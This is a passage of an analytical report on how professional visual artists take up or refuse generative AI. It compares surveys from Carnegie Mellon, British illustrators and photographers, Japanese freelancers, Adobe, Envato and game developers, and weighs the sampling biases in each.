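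Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in generated images. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a portrait of a young woman he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his intellectual effort. A blogger who had used the picture without permission had to apologise and pay him 500 yuan. The ruling does not protect every generated image, but an artist who works for clients in both China and the United States could own the copyright in a picture in China while anyone may copy it in the United States.

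### Which artists are likely to gain

The best-supported gain is speed, which should help most when an artist is paid per picture, sets the price, and has more work than they can finish. One example is a busy illustrator who uses AI for rough sketches, and who also keeps the copyright in what they draw. An employee on a fixed salary may just be given more tasks.

There is good evidence that hobbyists who adopt the tools will post more work, and some evidence that viewers on art sites will respond well to it. Hobbyists also have the least to lose from weak copyright protection. The case that the tools make artists more original is weak, except for those willing to make a great many pictures and pick out the few unusual ones.

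AI currently has little commercial appeal for painters who sell through galleries, unless they already have a reputation like Salle's. Higher income is the least certain gain from adopting the tools. Researchers could test whether AI raises income by tracking the invoices of similar artists before and after some of them adopted it, including those who went out of business.

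## Whether artists choose the tools or are pushed towards them

An illustrator might use an image generator for backgrounds because she finds trees dull to paint, or because her studio has halved the time it allows for each picture. Most surveys would count her as an adopter either way. But in the second case she is complying with her employer rather than choosing a tool that suits her, and she might drop it if the old deadlines came back.

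Clients can push artists towards AI without mentioning it, by offering less money or less time. They can also push artists away from it. For example, a publisher may forbid generators even though the illustrator would happily use one. Researchers who want to learn what artists prefer therefore need to ask about clients and employers as well as tools.

### A survey of 378 professional visual artists

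Harry Jiang, Jordan Taylor and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University asked about all of these in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Between October 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. Three quarters made their living mainly from their art.

| What the artists reported | Share |
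|---|---|
| Never use generative AI in their work | 85% |
| Never use image generators | 88% |
| Dislike generative AI | 99% |
| Strongly dislike it | 92% |
| Come across AI-generated images in their work every day | 45% |

The artists who had used AI often did so because an employer pressed them to or a client was already using it. Only a handful, including a graphic designer who worked with Adobe Firefly, had chosen to use image tools. Others had tried early generators and stopped. One illustrator gave up Midjourney after learning that its developers had used artists' pictures without permission.

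Most artists in this sample refused the tools, and many of the few who used them did so reluctantly. That fits the view that artists adopt AI under pressure, but the survey also suggests that pressure often fails. About a third of the artists said their superiors or clients encouraged AI use, while only 15 per cent ever used it. Even if every user had been encouraged, more than half of the encouraged artists never used it.

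### Employers who encourage AI and clients who forbid it

Another third of the artists said their superiors or clients discouraged AI, and 32 per cent reported neither. Some of those who answered "neither" got mixed messages. One illustrator's publishing clients strictly enforced a ban on AI, while advertising clients were more relaxed.

Encouragement came mostly from formal employers, who expected AI to save time. One respondent's former boss said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department that tried it had found it did some things much worse. An animator said AI was so strongly encouraged that it felt mandatory. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) cites a September 2026 *Straits Times* report of the same complaint from artists hired to draw.

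The people who discouraged artists from using AI were mostly freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. One scientific illustrator and concept artist said art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using AI. Many conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell prints.

An employee who objects to AI usually has only one boss and risks losing their whole salary. A freelancer with several clients can drop one who insists on AI, if the others provide enough work. But a freelancer who likes the tools may have to hide them from every client. Clients can therefore push artists to refuse AI just as they can push them to adopt it, and some of the 85 per cent might use AI if their clients allowed it. There cannot be many such people in this survey, because 99 per cent of the sample dislike AI, but there may be more in the profession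 as a whole.

Software companies add another kind of pressure by building generators into programs that artists already use. One graphic designer had not updated Photoshop "in ages" to avoid the new features. Another artist had stopped using Adobe's programs because they feared that the company would train AI on clients' work.

A third of the artists said clients or employers now expected work sooner, while 65 per cent had seen no change in deadlines.

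### How recruitment may overstate opposition

The researchers found 343 of the 378 artists through online communities. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, asked artists in his network to share a form on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Respondents had to show evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. The other 35 came through flyers at an artists' convention and direct invitations by artists he trusted.

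Checking portfolios keeps out impostors, but it doesn't make the sample typical. Artists who share a survey about AI probably have followers who agree with them. Many artists had moved to Bluesky or Tumblr because they objected to X's use of AI, so a survey posted on those sites would reach people who had already acted on their opposition. An illustrator who quietly used an AI generator at a game studio had less reason to spend unpaid time on the survey, and might not have wanted to admit using one to researchers connected with critics of AI.

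Jiang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that telling participants the study was about effects on the workplace may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. Most respondents lived in North America or Europe, and about two thirds identified as LGBTQ+, a far higher share than in the general population.

The 85 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many artists refuse AI. The descriptions of pressure are more useful, because even a one-sided sample can show that some employers demand the use of AI and some art directors punish it.

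### Illustrators asked to redraw generated pictures

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46 per cent of the 549 illustrators who responded had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the association's conclusion that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". The detailed figures below come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a summary of The Bookseller's report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

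| What illustrators reported in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
| Faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Faced demands for faster delivery | 27% |

These results all concern what clients did, and the coverage gives no figure for how many illustrators use AI themselves. An illustrator who redraws a client's AI-generated dragon may never have used an image generator, but the client has already used one to decide the pose and composition. A survey of tool use would probably count this illustrator as refusing AI. One 3D artist in the Carnegie Mellon study, for example, avoided image generators but had to "springboard off" generated images.

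Losing commissions may also make it harder for artists to refuse the tools. More than half of the illustrators said their income from illustration had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22 per cent said they had lost over half of it. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more. £2,500 is a fifth of the £12,500 median self-employed income found in the earlier survey of British visual artists.

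The Association of Illustrators recruited survey respondents through an open link and asked people to share it. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, said that the association would use the results in campaigning and that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes". The invitation began by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in briefs, all of which the survey then measured. Illustrators with a grievance had more reason to reply, although the association also asked for responses from people AI had not affected.

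The rise from 32 to 46 per cent may partly reflect who answered in each year. Among illustrators who identified with a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work, compared with 36 per cent of the others, so a larger share of marginalised respondents in 2026 would raise the overall figure. It could not explain the whole increase, however, because even 36 per cent is above the 2025 figure.

### Japan's freelancers

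A much larger survey gave a lower estimate of financial harm. The Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 responses online in October 2025 and released the results on January 20, 2026. About 12 per cent of respondents had lost income because of AI over the previous year, and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half their income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

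Those who lost income often described clients who pushed for lower fees and shorter deadlines and required them to use AI tools. This is the clearest report of clients requiring freelancers to use AI. In the Carnegie Mellon study, freelancers more often met clients who discouraged it. Despite these demands, 62.9 per cent of all the Japanese respondents neither used AI nor planned to.

The British and Japanese results conflict less than they appear to, because the British survey counted lost work and the Japanese survey counted lost income. An illustrator who lost one commission to AI but replaced it with another would be counted only in the British survey. The British survey also took place later.

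The Japanese sample consisted mostly of visual artists. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 54.2 per cent were illustrators and another 15 per cent drew manga. The league campaigns for rules on AI training, so its survey may also have attracted critics of the technology. The large sample, nearly 25,000 respondents, reduces chance error but would not correct for such a bias.

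About 10 per cent of the respondents had turned to income from outside creative work. Surveys of working artists miss people who have left the profession altogether. If artists who refuse AI are more likely to leave, the share of adopters among those who remain will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

### American graduates and the cost of trying AI

The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project surveyed over 2,000 American arts and design graduates from more than 100 colleges and universities in late 2025. They worked in many fields, including architecture, theatre and music. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 52 per cent of them used generative AI professionally, while 90 per cent were sceptical about it.

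At least 42 per cent of the graduates must have been both users and sceptics, which is about four in five of the users. Some may have been required to use AI. One artist told SNAAP that when she voiced doubts about AI, the reply was to "get over it", according to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI*. But many willing adopters also have doubts about AI, so scepticism alone is weak evidence of pressure.

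In a short film based on the survey, SNAAP also suggests that people who can "afford the risk" are more likely to adopt AI, though it has not attached a percentage to that description. In a related paper, the researchers ask who has "the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful".

A freelance illustrator who spends two weeks learning to use a generator may earn nothing from it, and may lose a client who finds out about it. An advertising agency can spread the time and risk over many people. One agency in the film employs somebody to follow developments in AI and teach the rest of the staff.

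SNAAP's film and Adobe's June 2026 survey both suggest that artists don't adopt AI mainly out of desperation. If they did, those with the least secure work should be the keenest to use it, but younger creatives were the least excited about AI in Adobe's survey. Adobe suggests that comfort with the tools may depend less on age than on confidence, stability and experience.

But secure artists may also work for the employers who push AI hardest. A salaried designer at a large company has the time, the training and the software licence, but also a manager who expects results. Even if the manager had insisted on the tools, the designer's adoption would look like the choice of someone secure enough to take the risk. The graduates' use also depended on how digital their work already was, and illustrators and other visual artists were more wary than people in other fields.

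### Why estimates of non-use range from 85 per cent to 1 per cent

Adobe and the research firm Advanis surveyed more than 400 creative professionals in March 2026. Only 1 per cent did not use AI, according to Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026). The average respondent spent 19 hours a week working with it.

| Survey | Who answered | Do not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 378 visual artists, mostly found through artists' social media | 85% |
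| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 freelancers and other creatives, mostly visual artists | 63%, with no plans to start |
| SNAAP | Over 2,000 arts and design graduates | About 48% |
| Adobe and Advanis | More than 400 creative professionals | 1% |

These surveys took place within about six months of one another, so change over time is unlikely to explain the differences. The mix of occupations probably explains some of them, since Adobe's respondents included at least one manager who designs app interfaces. The wording of the questions also contributes, since Adobe counted any use of AI while SNAAP asked about professional use. Who ran each survey and how they recruited respondents probably matter more, because artists' networks attract opponents of AI and a company that sells AI tools has reasons to study likely customers.

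In Gallup's surveys of American workers, roughly one in four employees in artistic occupations said they used AI frequently, compared with about one in five in the whole workforce. The artistic group may include musicians and writers, and the figure leaves out occasional users. Still, it suggests that artists are less united against AI than the Carnegie Mellon sample and less dependent on it than Adobe's.

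### How many job postings ask for AI skills

Job postings record what employers ask for, so they don't depend on which artists choose to answer a survey. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) looked for terms connected with generative AI among the skills required in American postings for designers, photographers, animators and other creative professionals.

| American postings for creative professionals | September 2025 | April 2026 |
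|---|---|---|
| Number of postings | About 10,500 | About 11,300 |
| Share asking for AI skills | 10% | 15% |

In April 2026, 18 per cent of postings from medium-sized and large employers asked for AI skills, compared with 8 per cent from small businesses. This fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that formal employers apply the most pressure. Larger employers' share of all postings rose from 64 to 69 per cent, but at the April rates that shift would add only about half a percentage point to the overall share asking for AI skills. Nearly all of the rise would have to come from employers adding AI to their requirements.

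Adobe took the September postings from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but took the April ones from Revelio Labs because Indeed had changed its policy. Some of the rise in AI requirements may therefore come from differences between the sources. The April figures are more reliable than the measured rise because they don't depend on comparing the two sets of postings.

Even in April, 85 per cent of the postings did not explicitly ask for AI skills. An artist who refuses the tools could still apply for most of these jobs, though some employers may introduce AI after hiring. Graphic designers accounted for 11 per cent of the postings that asked for AI, and video editors for 10 per cent. Adobe does not list illustrators among the main categories. Most freelance commissions never appear in job-posting data.

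People trying to enter the field seem to expect stronger demand than the job postings show. In an Adobe survey, 77 per cent of Americans training for creative work said generative AI would be very or extremely important to their careers. A brand designer said that knowing the tools would make it easier to get a job. Nobody ordered the designer to learn them, so in one sense this is a choice, but it is based on what employers might want.

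### Artists who prefer to use AI

Some artists clearly like the tools. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), based on the March survey, nearly nine in ten creatives said generative AI had improved their work. One who worked in animation said the quality and depth of their illustrations had "skyrocketed". These ratings may be generous, since people who use a tool for 19 hours a week have reason to believe it helps them, but it would be hard to explain them all as compliance.

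The tasks that artists give to AI also suggest some choice. In Adobe's survey of 1,433 creatives, 57.6 per cent of American photography professionals used AI substantially to remove distracting objects from backgrounds, but only 8.1 per cent did so to set up cameras and lights. Part of the gap exists because AI cannot physically set up equipment. But Adobe also found that creatives kept AI out of some tasks it could do, particularly those they felt made the work their own.

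Clients set some of these limits. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI to mock up ideas but not to generate people in finished advertisements. Another company allowed AI in final work only if the model's training was ethical and did not infringe copyright. An artist at either company might use AI only for rough sketches, and an observer could easily mistake the client's rule for the artist's preference.

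Secret use is harder to attribute to direct orders. An Envato survey of 1,033 creatives found that 58 per cent used AI every day and more than half did not tell their clients (May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). If those clients had demanded AI, the artists would have had little reason to hide it. The artists may simply find it useful. But a client who objects to AI can still set a deadline that is hard to meet without it, so some artists could be using it secretly to satisfy both demands.

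### Artists who gain clients by refusing

For some artists, refusing AI has become a selling point. An illustrator and comics artist in the Carnegie Mellon survey had a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom hired the artist partly for not using AI. Another illustrator, who also makes prints by traditional methods, said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

Illustration agents have noticed the same demand. *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and agencies did very well in 2025, partly because AI had made visible brushstrokes more valuable. Clients who want proof of human work may pay extra for it, which would help artists with a recognisable hand-drawn style.

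Few of the refusers surveyed by Jiang and colleagues seem to have gained financially, however. Of all respondents, 54 per cent said AI had reduced their income and 43 per cent were neutral, which leaves about 3 per cent who reported an increase. Only 17 per cent were positive about the future of their careers. One graphic designer and illustrator was surviving on a single freelance contract, for work too specialised to replace easily, and put this down to luck.

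Customers who pay for handmade work can support some artists, but probably not everyone who would like to refuse AI tools. Beginners have no established style to offer these customers and no long client list to choose from. The artists best able to refuse may therefore resemble those who can afford to experiment with AI, since both need enough work to get by if their choice turns out badly.

### Whether the market is shrinking

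People who argue that artists adopt AI because they have no alternative usually assume that there is less work available. British illustrators report losing commissions, and photographers report losing work in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). But Adobe's count of American job postings rose, though its sources call for some caution. Both could be true if salaried jobs are holding steady while freelancers lose small commissions. Several creatives told Adobe that clients now make their own social media pictures.

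The Association of Illustrators warned against blaming AI for all of its members' difficulties, because a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets had also hurt them. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, describes the change in the United States so far as a reorganisation of creative work. He suggests that artists may have to produce more versions and work more hours before their pay adjusts. An artist with plenty of commissions could then still feel forced to use AI, because each client expects more work.

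### Pictures made without a client

None of these surveys reports how many adopters would stop if their clients and employers no longer cared. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking artists whether they also use AI for pictures they make for themselves. A concept artist who uses it at a studio but never at home is probably complying, while one who also uses it for a personal comic probably likes it. Hobbyists have no clients to satisfy, so the many who post AI-assisted pictures on art sites have presumably chosen to use the tools.

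Professionals are harder to classify because their views can change after they start using AI. Many of the Chinese painters came to value it during the same years that clients and colleagues expected them to use it. An artist might start because an employer requires it and continue by choice, or start out of curiosity and later find that a client has shortened every deadline to reflect the time saved. Following the same artists through a change in company policy would help distinguish these cases, especially if an employer made AI optional after requiring it and researchers could see who kept using it.

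## Which responses are growing

The clearest growth is in adoption. Surveys repeated a year apart show more creative workers using AI every day. The share who deliberately avoid it is small but has also grown, and people who make games have turned sharply against it. Photographers may also be showing fewer pictures online, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the published percentages.

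A single survey can show how many people use AI, but not whether that number is rising. Only a few organisations have asked similar questions more than once, and most of them group illustrators with designers, video makers or programmers.

### Photographers' websites in 2025 and 2026

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members about copyright and AI in January 2025 and January 2026. About 600 replied to the second survey. PetaPixel reported a 46 per cent fall in the number of photos publicly visible on members' websites, which the association inferred was due to "most likely concern over the illegal scraping of their work".

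The 46 per cent does not match the averages published alongside it. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* gives an average of 14,000 visible pictures per photographer in 2025 and 9,000 in 2026, a fall of 36 per cent. The association also reports a 65 per cent drop in commissioned pictures that members licensed, but the averages fell from 10,500 to 4,800, or 54 per cent.

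The headline percentages probably compare totals. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives totals of roughly 1.8 million and 628,000 licensed pictures, a fall of 65 per cent. Dividing each total by the average per photographer suggests that about 170 photographers answered this question in 2025 and about 130 in 2026. Part of the reported fall would therefore come from fewer people answering, and the sample would be far smaller than 600. For visible pictures, 36 per cent is therefore the better estimate.

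Even that figure may not mean that photographers took pictures down, because different members may have replied each year. An average of 14,000 pictures also suggests that a few people have very large archives. Suppose 150 photographers average 14,000 pictures, and five of them have 150,000 each. If those five don't reply the next year and the other 145 report the same numbers as before, the average drops to about 9,300.

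It is also unclear what the association counted. Its press release, the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), refers to fewer photographs "being uploaded to their websites", while press reports refer to fewer visible photographs. Photographers who stop uploading still have their old pictures on display, so a fall in visible pictures means that someone removed them or that the sample changed. Fewer uploads could also have a simpler cause than scraping, since photographers with fewer commissions have fewer new pictures to show.

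In 2026, 89.9 per cent of members did not want to license their work for AI training, up by 5.8 per cent. The 2025 figure was 84 or 85 per cent, depending on whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. The rise shows a harder attitude towards AI companies but not necessarily more withdrawal of work from public view, because photographers can refuse to sell training rights and still keep every picture online.

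The survey's financial results also need careful reading. The press release says income was "down by 142%", which is impossible. The figure is the rise in average losses to AI, from about £14,400 to £34,900 per person. Respondents' overall income rose by 10 per cent. Dividing the $1.4 million total loss reported by PetaPixel by the average of $48,000 implies that only about 29 people gave an amount. The share of members who had lost work to AI rose from 30 per cent in September 2024 to 58 per cent in early 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, and was still 58 per cent a year later.

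### Other evidence on withdrawal

Of the 203 visual artists in the survey, 60 per cent had cut back on what they shared online. This suggests that withdrawal had grown by 2024, but one survey cannot show whether it has grown since.

The studies of art sites don't show a single long-term trend either. The estimated gap in uploads widened over time on Unsplash, while the drop in posting on LOFTER began to shrink within six months.

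*Brave New World?*, a joint report by five British organisations, also suggests that more creators are keeping work offline. The organisations are campaigning for rules on consent and payment, so they have a reason to emphasise this. Art sites could provide better evidence by publishing how many established artists delete their accounts each month and how many later return.

### Envato's two reports

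Envato, which belongs to Shutterstock and sells AI tools, surveyed over 1,700 creatives in 2025 and 1,033 in 2026. Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art* describes the first survey, and May compares the two.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 49% | 58% |
| Actively avoid AI | 3% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 48% | 34% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. If both samples were random, the nine-point rise in daily use would have a margin of error of about four points either way, and the five-point rise in avoidance about two, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain either. But the respondents were different people each year, and a change in their mix of occupations or countries could produce a similar shift.

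Daily use and deliberate avoidance can both grow if undecided people make up their minds. An illustrator who tried a generator occasionally in 2025 might be using it for every commission by 2026, while a colleague might have given it up after a client objected. In Envato's surveys, most of the change was towards use. In 2026, 87 per cent of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally, and some of the other 13 per cent did not describe themselves as avoiding it.

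Many AI users hid their use from clients in both years. In 2025 about half of the respondents admitted using AI on client work without saying so, and some worried that telling clients would undercut their rates. In 2026 more than half of AI users had done the same on key client work. The 2026 figure leaves out non-users and covers only key work, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether secrecy is increasing.

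Only one in four saw a financial benefit in 2026, so higher income was not the reason most people were using AI more. Pressure from clients may explain some of the rise, since six in ten respondents to the first survey said clients now assumed AI made everything quicker and cheaper.

Someone who uses AI only to sort invoices every morning also counts as a daily user. Envato asked about stages of work from research and administration to editing, and over a third of AI users in 2026 regularly used agentic tools, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

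### Three years of game developer surveys

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event, surveys people who make and sell video games and has asked them about AI in several consecutive years.

| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI themselves | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| Think it has a negative effect on the industry | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Think it has a positive effect | 21% | 13% | 7% |

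The data for the first two years come from GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025), which had over 3,000 respondents. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) had over 2,300, but the organisers had changed the questions and tried to reach more marketers, investors and support staff. They warn that the years can't be reliably compared until 2027.

Use of generative AI among people who make games may therefore have fallen even though the overall figure stayed at 36 per cent. In 2026, 30 per cent of people at game studios used it, compared with 58 per cent at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. If the second group made up a larger share of the new survey, their higher use could have offset a fall at the studios.

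The new sample is a less likely explanation for the change in opinion. Business staff use AI more than most developers do, so including more of them should have made the results more favourable to AI, if anything. Instead, the share of respondents with a negative view rose by 22 points in a year. Among visual and technical artists, that share reached 64 per cent, the highest of any group that GDC lists.

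Artists may keep using AI even as they grow more hostile to it. A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Still, only 4 per cent of respondents in 2025 and 6 per cent in 2026 worked at companies that required AI use. In both years, 16 per cent worked at companies that banned it.

The survey also covers much more than image generators. Among respondents who used AI in 2026, 74 per cent used ChatGPT, 81 per cent used AI for research or brainstorming, and 47 per cent used it for daily tasks such as writing emails. Only 19 per cent used it to generate game assets such as pictures, models or sounds. They make up about 7 per cent of all respondents, and some were probably programmers or designers rather than artists.

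### Adobe's repeated questions

Adobe's March 2026 survey, published in April, repeated some questions from August 2025. The share of creatives who said AI helped them produce content faster rose from 88 to 94 per cent, and the share who said it made them at least 50 per cent faster rose from 42 to 58 per cent.

This survey is better for tracking how people use AI than whether they use it. Only 1 per cent of the March respondents did not use it, so adoption had almost no room to grow. Even in this enthusiastic sample, 45 per cent called AI a necessary evil that they disliked but had to use, down from 49 per cent in August. The share who would never trust it to generate final assets fell from 45 to 42 per cent. The survey covered about 400 creatives in March and a similar number in August, so either change could easily be due to chance.

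Adobe also surveys creators, a broad group that includes hobbyists and people who make content for social media. Woodbridge and O'Hare note that 86 per cent of the 16,000 creators in its 2025 survey used generative AI. Adobe again surveyed more than 16,000 creators for its *Creators’ Toolkit Report* (2026), and eWeek's *Adobe Says 87% of Creators See AI Driving Growth* reports that 75 per cent described AI as integrated or essential to their work.

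The 86 and 75 per cent figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall in use. The second covers only people who use or have tried AI, and it measures how much they rely on it. A hobbyist who tried a generator once could have counted as a user in the first survey without calling AI essential in the second.

### Why the surveys disagree

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different impressions of how common AI use is. In *The state of the creative industry 2026*, May (2026) reports on a survey of readers of the magazine Creative Boom and other creatives. Creative Bloq reports on another by Poliigon, which supplies materials for 3D artists.

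| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe, March 2026 | More than 400 American creative professionals | 99% use AI |
| Creative Boom, 2026 | 882 creative professionals, mostly in Britain and the United States | 86% use AI tools |
| Poliigon, 2025 | 3,779 3D artists | 22% use AI at least a few times a week |

At the other extreme, 85 per cent of the visual artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey never use AI.

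The mix of occupations can produce large differences even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose 20 per cent of the creatives in a survey are illustrators, of whom 15 per cent use AI, while 80 per cent of the others use it. Overall use is then

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 80% = 3% + 64% = 67%.

A headline that two thirds of creatives use AI would be accurate, but a reader could easily assume that most illustrators do. A change in the mix of respondents can also create a false trend. If only 10 per cent of next year's respondents are illustrators, overall use will rise to 73.5 per cent even if nobody changes their habits. This is the main reason to be cautious about Envato's nine-point rise.

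A survey's sponsor influences who answers it. In March, Adobe surveyed creatives together with marketers and asked about campaign content, so many of the creatives probably made advertisements and social media posts. Aftershoot, which sells AI software to photographers, surveyed more than 1,000 of its own users, according to Digital Camera World's *64% of photographers say clients don’t even notice the use of AI*. Such a survey can show what customers think of the product but not how many photographers use AI.

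Commercial interest does not explain every high figure, however. Creative Boom's survey found that 86 per cent used AI, but only 10 per cent thought its overall effect on the industry was positive. May concludes that creatives are adapting "under duress". Adobe and Envato both sell AI tools, but their results differed in the same year. Adobe's June study found that 38 per cent of creatives used AI daily, compared with 58 per cent in Envato's.

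"Using AI" also covers very different things in surveys, so the same artists can appear to have accepted AI or to mostly ignore it, depending on the question. In Poliigon's survey, 22 per cent of 3D artists used AI at least a few times a week, but 74 per cent had used an image generator at some point. Only 32 per cent had ever used a 3D model generator, and under 5 per cent used one at least a few times a week.

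Hiding AI use probably matters less than these differences. People who hide it from clients may still admit it in an anonymous survey, though an artist answering friends who oppose AI may be less candid. If only half of the AI users in the Carnegie Mellon survey admitted it, the true share would be 30 per cent instead of 15, still far below Adobe's 99 per cent.

### Established artists and newcomers

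The share of artists who use AI can rise because established artists change their minds or because newcomers start with it. If ten people who refuse AI leave a profession of 100 and ten who use it join, the share rises by ten percentage points even though nobody changed their mind. Surveys that sample different people each year cannot separate these causes.

The clearest evidence of established artists changing their minds comes from Meng and colleagues, who followed the same Chinese digital painters for five years. Pixiv is the clearest example of growth through newcomers, who posted most of its AI images while very few established illustrators switched to making them. Some of this contrast arises because the studies define adoption differently. A painter who used AI for a background would count as an adopter in the Chinese study but not in the Pixiv one.

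Many people who hope to enter creative work expect to rely on AI. Adobe estimates that about twelve million Americans are training for creative careers, roughly three times the number of current professionals and students combined. Of those in training, 93 per cent are switching from other work, such as engineering or accounting, and 56 per cent have no formal creative education. They cannot all find jobs in a field this small, so their enthusiasm for AI may have a limited effect on the field.

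Newcomers to the profession use AI less than some more experienced workers. In Adobe's June study, about 18 per cent of Americans with one or two years' experience used AI daily, compared with 47 per cent of those with six to nine years. The published percentages suggest that the first group had only about 41 people, but the gap is large. Older workers also used AI more than younger ones in the 2026 game survey, by 46 per cent to 34 per cent.

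Envato's first survey found the opposite, with more than half of Generation Z using AI daily, a larger share than in older groups. Envato may have reached young freelancers keen on new software, whereas Adobe's newest professionals included people who wanted to learn the craft first. One respondent aged 18 to 24 told Adobe that they learned most from their mistakes and that AI often skipped this stage. Age is also a poor way to identify artists who started with AI, because newcomers to the profession may be older people changing careers.

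### Trends among illustrators, photographers, designers and 3D artists

Evidence of a trend is weakest for illustrators, because the repeated surveys rarely report their answers separately. In Adobe's June study, 34 per cent of American illustrators and 41 per cent of graphic designers used AI daily. Judging from the published percentages, Adobe surveyed only about 85 illustrators and 123 graphic designers, so this gap could be due to chance. A quarter of the illustrators were sceptical of AI or opposed to it, compared with 13 per cent of the designers.

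AI-assisted work is probably growing among established commercial illustrators, as it did among the Chinese painters, while fully AI-generated pictures come mainly from newcomers. Refusal remains common among illustrators, and no repeated survey shows it declining. The Carnegie Mellon survey reached many artists who refuse the tools, but the researchers would have to repeat it to show whether such artists are starting to use them.

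Growing use among established professionals is much clearer for photographers. VSCO, which makes photo-editing software, surveyed 401 professional and amateur photographers. PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (2026) reports that 44 per cent said they had used more AI in 2025 than in the year before, and that only 4 per cent of working photographers had never used it. Respondents were describing changes in their own habits, so this growth is not explained by newcomers.

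In the same survey, 68 per cent of professionals used AI at least weekly, compared with 34 per cent of hobbyists. But Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* cautions that the overall figure of 83 per cent includes uses of AI that aren't generative. A photographer who uses AI only to sort wedding pictures would count.

An earlier industry survey suggests that occasional use of AI was already normal in 2025. Digital Camera World's *Only 12.3 percent of respondents didn’t use AI* reports that 53 per cent of respondents used it as needed, 32 per cent used it regularly, and about one in eight did not use it. These figures are not directly comparable with VSCO's because the two surveys reached different people and asked different questions.

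Photographers may be using AI more while becoming less willing to license their pictures for training, but the Association of Photographers' surveys cannot show how many members do both.

Designers probably account for much of the growth in adoption in the general surveys, because employers already ask many of them for AI skills and their work includes tasks such as resizing images and preparing presentations. Graphic designers were the least sceptical profession in Adobe's American results, but they were also prominent among the strongest sceptics across the United States, Britain and Japan. Established designers are using AI more in their jobs, and people training to become designers treat it as a qualification they will need.

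Few 3D artists regularly used AI tools in 2025, and future use may depend heavily on how good the tools become. Sixty-eight per cent had never used a 3D model generator, and those who had were more often amateurs than professionals. Only 9 per cent of companies banned AI, so bans can explain little of the difference between the two groups. Creative Bloq suggests that these generators were still too limited for finished work. If so, some artists who avoided them may start using them when they improve. Artists in the games industry may be slower to do so, since their objections have grown even as the tools have improved.
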